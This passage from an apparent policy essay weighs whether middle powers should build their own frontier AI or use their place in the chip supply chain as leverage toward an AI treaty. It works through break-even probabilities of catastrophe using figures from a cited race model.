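Several authors think middle powers have better sources of bargaining power. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, advises them to bargain with the United States, which needs their help to stay ahead of China. They could build data centers for American companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models, invest in those companies, and support American foreign policy. If the United States still denied them access, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Davidson does not recommend that they develop frontier AI themselves, because catching up looks very hard.

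The Forethought plan is mainly about access and security, but it also says that middle powers should demand a pause if the United States appeared to be heading for total dominance. Davidson expects that the United States might refuse, especially if it thought the risk of losing control was low. The plan also warns that middle powers will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so they should press their demands early. A frontier program that took years to build would have the same problem.

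Brookings points to the same assets but opposes using them as threats. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, memory chips and other products that the American technology industry depends on. The report argues that open pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid, and that visible mutual dependence gives all sides a reason for restraint. It recommends that middle powers build enough capacity of their own, mainly in industrial AI and robotics, to be able to change suppliers.

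The United States may resist even that. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative that includes the European Union, Japan and South Korea. According to Brookings, the draft says members cannot also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. The United States would probably object more strongly to a rival frontier program than to an independent industrial coalition.

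Supply-chain leverage is also temporary. In a summary of an interview with Leicht, Reed (2026) notes that the United States would have an incentive to replace its foreign suppliers with domestic production. That could take years for the most complex equipment, but a country that used its leverage aggressively would strengthen the incentive.

Withholding supplies has an advantage over entering the race, because carrying out the threat might slow the race instead of adding a racer. Suppose three leading developers each lost half their chips and still put half of the remainder into capability research. By the formulas in Gan's model, the dangerous period would last 22 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%. The developers could undo most of this by moving chips from customers to research. If they moved almost all of them, the period would last 18.3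 months. But few companies could afford to give up that revenue, so a shortage would probably slow them at least somewhat.

Selling the same chips to China would be more dangerous because it would give the follower more computing power. In Gan's two-country example, this shortens the time the follower needs to catch up and makes a pause harder to monitor. A middle power that wanted a treaty would therefore do better to threaten to withhold chips from both sides than to switch from supplying one to supplying the other.

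### How much likelier a treaty would have to become

The last premise compares the extra danger from entry with the better prospects for a treaty. This break-even calculation is the author's own, using figures from Gan's model. Three racing developers face a 75% probability of catastrophe, and a treaty that works like a common rule cuts it to 6%. If there is a 20% chance of a treaty without entry, the overall probability of catastrophe is 80% of 75% plus 20% of 6%, or 61.2%.

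Now suppose that entry raises the risk of the race to 81%. If *q* is the chance of a treaty after entry, the overall risk is the same as before when

81% × (1 − *q*) + 6% × *q* = 61.2%,

which gives a *q* of about 26%. Entry reduces the danger only if it raises the chance of a treaty by more than about six percentage points.

Entry has to raise the chance of a treaty by proportionally more when a treaty is otherwise unlikely. It has to raise a 1% chance to about 9%, but a 50% chance only to 54%. The people most likely to favor entry are probably those who see little hope of a treaty without it, and they need entry to make a treaty several times more likely.

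The table shows how the required chance changes with the other inputs. The chance without entry is 20% in every row.

| Assumption | Race risk without entry | Race risk with entry | Risk under the treaty | Chance of a treaty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 75% | 81% | 6% | 26% |
| The entrant races and adds its own danger | 75% | 83% | 6% | 28% |
| The entrant is careful | 75% | 80% | 6% | 25% |
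| The program stays far behind | 75% | 75% | 6% | 20% |
| The treaty allows at most a year's delay | 75% | 81% | 47% | 34% |
| Entry delays the treaty | 75% | 81% | 6% without entry, 34% with it | 42% |
| The starting risk is lower | 25% | 32% | 3.8% | 40% |

The strength and timing of the treaty matter more than how careful the entrant is. A weak treaty removes less danger, so its probability has to rise more to offset the same added risk. In the delayed-treaty row, the parties sign only after a quarter of the race's cumulative hazard has passed, and the treaty then removes the rest. Such a delay could easily happen if the leaders refused to negotiate until the program had shown it could compete.

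A lower starting risk also weakens the case for entry. Entry adds seven percentage points of risk in that row, about as much as in the others, but the treaty can remove only about 21 points instead of 69. Someone who is less worried about AI should therefore require a larger improvement in the treaty's prospects before accepting another racer.

A program that stays far behind gives the leaders little reason to negotiate, because it is too weak to worry them. The bargaining argument might justify entry if the program frightened the leaders before it became dangerous. If all developers shared a single danger, as in Polborn's model, another developer could lower the risk even without a treaty, so entry would not need the bargaining argument.

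Gaining better treaty terms is a weaker reason to enter the race than raising the chance of a treaty. If entry left that chance at 20%, overall risk would rise from 61.2% to 66%. The middle power would benefit from better terms only if the parties signed the treaty and no catastrophe followed, which has a probability of about 19%. To offset the extra 4.8 percentage points of risk, the better terms would have to be worth about a quarter of everything the country would lose in a catastrophe. Guaranteed access to AI could be very valuable, but it is hard to see how it could be worth that much to a country whose citizens might all die.

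If a country gains bargaining power without entering the race, any increase in the chance of a treaty lowers the overall risk. For example, if it used its place in the chip supply chain and the race risk stayed at 75%, each percentage point it added to the chance of a treaty would lower the overall risk by about 0.7 points.
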